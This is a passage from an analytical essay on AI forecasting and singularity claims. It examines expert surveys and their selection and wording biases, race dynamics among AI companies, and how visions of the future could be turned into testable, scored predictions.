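Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, make the case most carefully. They ask why anyone expects AI to transform society, either inevitably (strong transformationalism) or probably (weak transformationalism), and leave open whether it will help or harm people. Sceptics also divide into weak and strong. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, still forecast the distant future, but with different curves. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

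Everybody in this argument has to answer three questions, knowingly or not, and Fisher and Severini say that technical knowledge alone cannot settle them:

- **Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and would we know?** If intelligence depends on biology, as some philosophers hold, machines cannot have an intelligence explosion.
- **How far ahead can we predict?** Kurzweil draws his pattern from the Big Bang onwards. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.
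- **Do innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up?** If they do, progress accelerates towards a singularity. If they only keep up, it stays steady, and if they fall behind, it stagnates.

Fisher and Severini are right to want historians and philosophers in the discussion, because an engineer who can train a language model has no special knowledge of how technology develops over centuries. But they exaggerate when they say that none of these answers is open to scientific proof. A forecaster can avoid the first question by describing what a machine does. A machine that could do every office job would transform society whether or not philosophers called it intelligent. The third question partly concerns things economists measure, such as the falling productivity of research. Those measurements can help us forecast the next few years, but not 2100. A strong transformationalist needs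 certainty about all three questions, which no one can have, while a weak one needs only a reasonable estimate.

### Words that can't be wrong

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) tried to establish what the debate about the singularity was about. He concluded that all the careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity after which the old ways of measuring and predicting stop working. But they describe two very different futures, one in which machines surpass people and may destroy them, and another in which people merge with machines and overcome disease and ageing. A prediction of "the singularity by 2045" could therefore come true through human extinction or through something close to immortality.

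The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025), in *Conjuring the End*, thinks this vagueness is useful to the people who sell AI. Listeners can supply their own hopes, so more of them believe the promises, and their belief raises the value of AI companies. This is plausible, but Schwarz doesn't test it. One could check whether investors pay more for companies whose promises are vaguer, after allowing for their revenue and technology.

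Some sceptics use words just as loosely. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) calls AGI a suspect idea because we can't agree on what intelligence is, but also says that AI "is not intelligent at all". The lack of an agreed definition would undermine that claim as much as it undermines predictions that a machine will be intelligent.

The first claim is true of only some forecasts. Kurzweil predicts a millionfold expansion of intelligence without giving a unit of measurement, but his bet with Kapor has three judges and a deadline. The vagueness is a fault in particular sentences, and their writers could correct it.

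### Curves without causes

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, predicted an unstoppable wave of technology in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Unlike Kurzweil, he does not say that the universe has a purpose. But Fisher and Severini object that he treats technology itself as a giant living out its own fate, so that a metaphor replaces destiny in the argument. They also report that Suleyman sometimes points to demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. Those are real causes, so the criticism is too harsh on the book as a whole, but they only explain past growth in technology and don't show that it must continue.

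A trend can be a good basis for prediction even when nobody understands its cause. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give Moore's law as a very successful example. They suggest deciding which trends to trust by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived.

Robin Hanson's series of revolutions, from hunting to farming to industry, does badly on this test. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and Hanson would have calculated a different date for the next one. Moore's law does better, because it is hard to think of a change that would reliably have broken it as long as industrial civilisation and free markets survived.

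Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing holds up about as well as Moore's law, but his chart of evolutionary milestones does not. Mammals spread after an asteroid helped kill off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If it had missed, the later milestones would have come at other times or not at all, so it is hard to see them as the product of a law.

### Who answers the survey?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and turned to surveys of experts. From these he concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century and that superintelligence might soon follow. Fisher and Severini argue that he let singularity thinking back in without noticing:

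1. Belief in a coming singularity was common in the AI community at the time.
2. People who believed in it were more likely to answer a survey about it. In the more recent survey, which Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, only 31 per cent of the people invited replied.
3. About 68 per cent of those who replied came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run.
4. So the survey may have measured the belief that Bostrom thought he had set aside, and made it look like a scientific finding.

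The low response rate makes it hard to know what the invited group as a whole thought. In the combined results, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, so about half of those who replied gave that year or an earlier one. That half made up only 15 per cent of the people invited. Depending on the views of the 69 per cent who did not reply, the share of the whole group expecting an even chance by 2040 could have been anywhere between about 15 and 85 per cent. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged this problem.

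The conferences are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Participants at one, which was about AGI, gave a median date of 2040. The other was about the philosophy and theory of AI, and its participants gave a median of 2048. One of its main speakers was Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of the field. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the hundred most cited authors in AI, and those who replied gave a median of 2050. So the choice of people changed the median by about a decade, but Bostrom's phrase "by mid-century" roughly covers all three groups.

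In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala found no real difference between predictions by experts and non-experts, so it seemed hardly to matter who made them. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Among AGI researchers, 54 per cent of predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The number of predictions is small, but the results support Fisher and Severini's suspicion. People who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner, though that may be partly because they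 know more about it.

If Bostrom's date reflected the views of enthusiasts, a broader sample of researchers should give much later dates. AI Impacts has since surveyed people who published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
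| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

In the first two larger surveys, the date was about twenty years later, as Fisher and Severini would expect. But part of that gap exists because AI Impacts asked a harder question, about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. By 2023 the broader group's date was only seven years later than the one from Müller and Bostrom's survey, even on the harder question. It had moved thirteen years closer in one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The respondents were probably reacting to what these machines could do, although some may have been caught up in the excitement.

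The answers to the 2023 survey also depended heavily on wording, which is a worse problem than selection. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task*, the median answer was 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the median was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. That gap is too large for either date to be treated as a measurement.

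Larger surveys also cannot remove an error that the respondents share. Suppose that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* answers is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. If ρ is 0.1, Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were worth about 9.5 independent people, and the 2,778 respondents of 2023 were worth about 10. Nobody knows the real correlation. Fisher and Severini's argument would be much stronger if somebody asked the respondents how they had arrived at their dates and found that many had taken them from Kurzweil or Bostrom.

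Journalists rely on expert opinion more loosely. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that reporters assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they had worked on the technology, while treating critics as a token sceptical voice. Experience of training models helps someone judge whether training can go wrong, but it is much less useful for judging whether governments would respond in time or how a machine could kill eight billion people. Geoffrey Hinton has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists is one of temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed". But Ball goes too far in saying that the real answer to these warnings concerns their framing and not the probabilities, because a better framing would not show how likely the disaster is.

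### How belief could make itself true

Fisher and Severini argue that people who think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. President Trump reasons in a similar way. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins with AI wins" and reports his argument that any attempt to rein in AI would help China.

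A company can have good reason to race for AGI without being certain that AGI is possible. Suppose it values being first at $5 trillion, and that spending an extra $50 billion would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points if AGI is possible. The expected gain is $500 billion multiplied by the probability that AGI is possible, so the spending is worthwhile if that probability is above 10 per cent. A critic who persuaded the company's leaders to lower their estimate from certainty to 30 per cent would not change their decision.

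In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, a TIME opinion piece, the scholar of religion Liz Bucar (2026) argues that technology leaders' eschatology is shaping what they build behind closed doors. She uses the word for anyone's beliefs about where things are heading, religious or not. Her political examples are Zohran Mamdani, who thinks people can build a better future with free childcare and buses, and Stephen Miller, who thinks the good society existed in the past and can return through mass deportations. Bucar writes that "your eschatology shapes your ethics", and in both cases the leader's picture of the future guides what his followers think they ought to do now.

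The story probably does take the place of evidence, but it doesn't determine what someone will do. Yudkowsky, Altman and the founders of effective accelerationism all expect superintelligence to transform everything, yet Yudkowsky wants to ban it, Altman is building it and the accelerationists want it sooner. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but one left Anthropic and the other stayed. Much depends on whether someone believes superintelligence can be stopped.

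The best evidence that this belief has influenced a decision is an email that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Altman was trying to persuade a wealthy backer, so the email may not give all his reasons, but he wrote it in private and before he had a product to advertise. Schwarz quotes Altman as later saying he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million a year or $50 billion, as long as it could pay the bills and was making AGI.

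Statements like these show how a few leaders explained themselves, but not what they would have done without the belief, and money could explain much of their behaviour. Kahn, in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, compares Musk's prediction about money to that of a preacher who says the millennium is coming and asks for a tithe. Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Will Manidis wants the industry to develop an "apologetic", the term for a reasoned defence of a faith to outsiders. If leaders use religious language mainly to win people over, it is better evidence about their audience than about the leaders themselves.

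Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Amodei, offers a third explanation in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay for The Free Press. She discusses the joke at Bay Area parties that AI researchers are "building God", and says that nobody she has met means it literally. She says they use it as shorthand for how powerful they expect the technology to become. If she is right, the forecast came first and the religious language followed, whereas Bucar's argument depends on the reverse order. Balwit works for one of the companies in question, but she is also in a good position to know what people there mean by the joke.

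Even a mistaken belief about a race can help produce the thing people are racing for. In 1939 Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of coming second helped drive the American project, although Germany never came close to building one. But the project succeeded only because uranium can sustain a chain reaction, whereas the alchemists, who were at least as determined, never turned lead into gold.

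Belief can speed up the development of a technology only if that technology is possible. Investment in data centres mostly shows how many people expect AGI, so it is poor evidence that they are right. The capabilities of the resulting systems are much better evidence.

### What a defender can reply

Sceptics have their own pictures of history. Modis saw S-curves nearly everywhere. According to Lawfare, the science writer Adam Becker rejects the dream of an immortal future in space and asks people to accept physical limits. Such limits exist, but accepting them does not tell us whether they lie just above human intelligence or far beyond it. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, argued even more directly from a symbol. Dnes.bg's *Създателите на ИИ се ужасяват от това, че се превръщат в Бог* repeats his remark that talk of AGI is about creating God, that he is a firm atheist,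 and that he therefore doesn't believe in AGI. The joke is a bad argument, because a machine could do every office job without being divine.

A belief can also be true despite a dubious origin, and rejecting it as false because of that origin is the genetic fallacy. Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors found a peaceful world state, and he later said the book had influenced him. Wells's completion narrative was right about atomic bombs but wrong about the world state.

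Defenders can also point to measured progress, since AI has improved faster than many cautious people expected. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best system would score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, and it scored 50 per cent. Salon still describes language models as souped-up versions of the predictive text on a phone. Even if that description is accurate, it would not have helped anyone predict what the models have done since. This progress is strong evidence against the claim that AI has stalled, but much weaker evidence that history is about to end, because a system can pass every test we have and still leave people with plenty of problems.

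Like Yudkowsky, Eden complains that ridicule has often replaced argument. Some critics attack the plot of *Terminator*, in which a machine hates people, although most serious writers worry about machines that are indifferent to us. Eden is right about this, but he also says that experts largely agree about when human-level AI will come, and the surveys don't support that claim.

Finally, Boden and Acemoglu have good reasons to distrust long forecasts, but people who refuse to forecast still have to make decisions that depend on the future, such as how many doctors to train. A country that starts training a radiologist today is assuming that hospitals will need one in the late 2030s. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring them, so the countries that ignored him chose better.

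### Rewriting a sentence about destiny

Kurzweil called the singularity our "destiny" in a 2001 talk that Fisher and Severini cite, and he understands it as the merger of human and machine intelligence. Put simply, his claim is that it is our destiny to merge with machines. It takes four steps to turn this into a forecast:

1. **Define the event.** Ten million people with no medical need for it have a device inside the skull that connects them to AI. A published trial shows that they solve at least twice as many problems an hour as similar people who use the same AI on a screen. The comparison with a screen is there because otherwise anyone with a phone might count as merged.
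2. **Set a date.** The deadline is 31 December 2045, to match Kurzweil's year for the singularity.
3. **Give a probability.** Five per cent will do as an illustration. Kurzweil would presumably choose a much higher number.
4. **Say who decides.** Two auditors, whom both sides choose in advance, check the sales records and the trial. If they can't find reliable figures, the forecast counts as false.

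The new version can turn out to be a poor forecast. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 2045 passes without the ten million implants, someone who said 5 per cent gets a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025, and someone who took "destiny" to mean 100 per cent gets 1, the maximum. If the implants do arrive, the penalties are 0.9025 and zero. People can also revise the number as evidence comes in. If only a few thousand healthy people had implants by 2038, even an enthusiast would have to lower it.

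Reducing a story to a single forecast can leave out part of what its author meant. Kurzweil might be right in spirit even if the forecast failed, for instance because people merged with machines through a headset or by uploading their minds instead of through the device it named. Armstrong and colleagues warn that authors may not accept the predictions others extract from their work, and advise looking for the most reasonable version instead of the easiest to refute. Several forecasts with different devices and dates would be fairer to Kurzweil than one.

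Extraction can also show that a grand claim rules out very few futures. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a mathematical argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible situation. The argument still allows a machine that beats every human in any situation a human will ever meet, so it doesn't rule out superintelligence, although it sounds as if it does.

The word "destiny" also suggests that merging with machines is good. The forecast doesn't include that judgment, since someone could think the merger 90 per cent likely and still campaign against it. Anyone who recommends the merger therefore has to argue for it separately.

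Kurzweil's larger claim, that intelligence will fill the universe, can't be rewritten as a bet in this way. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy alone, so no one would be around to settle it.
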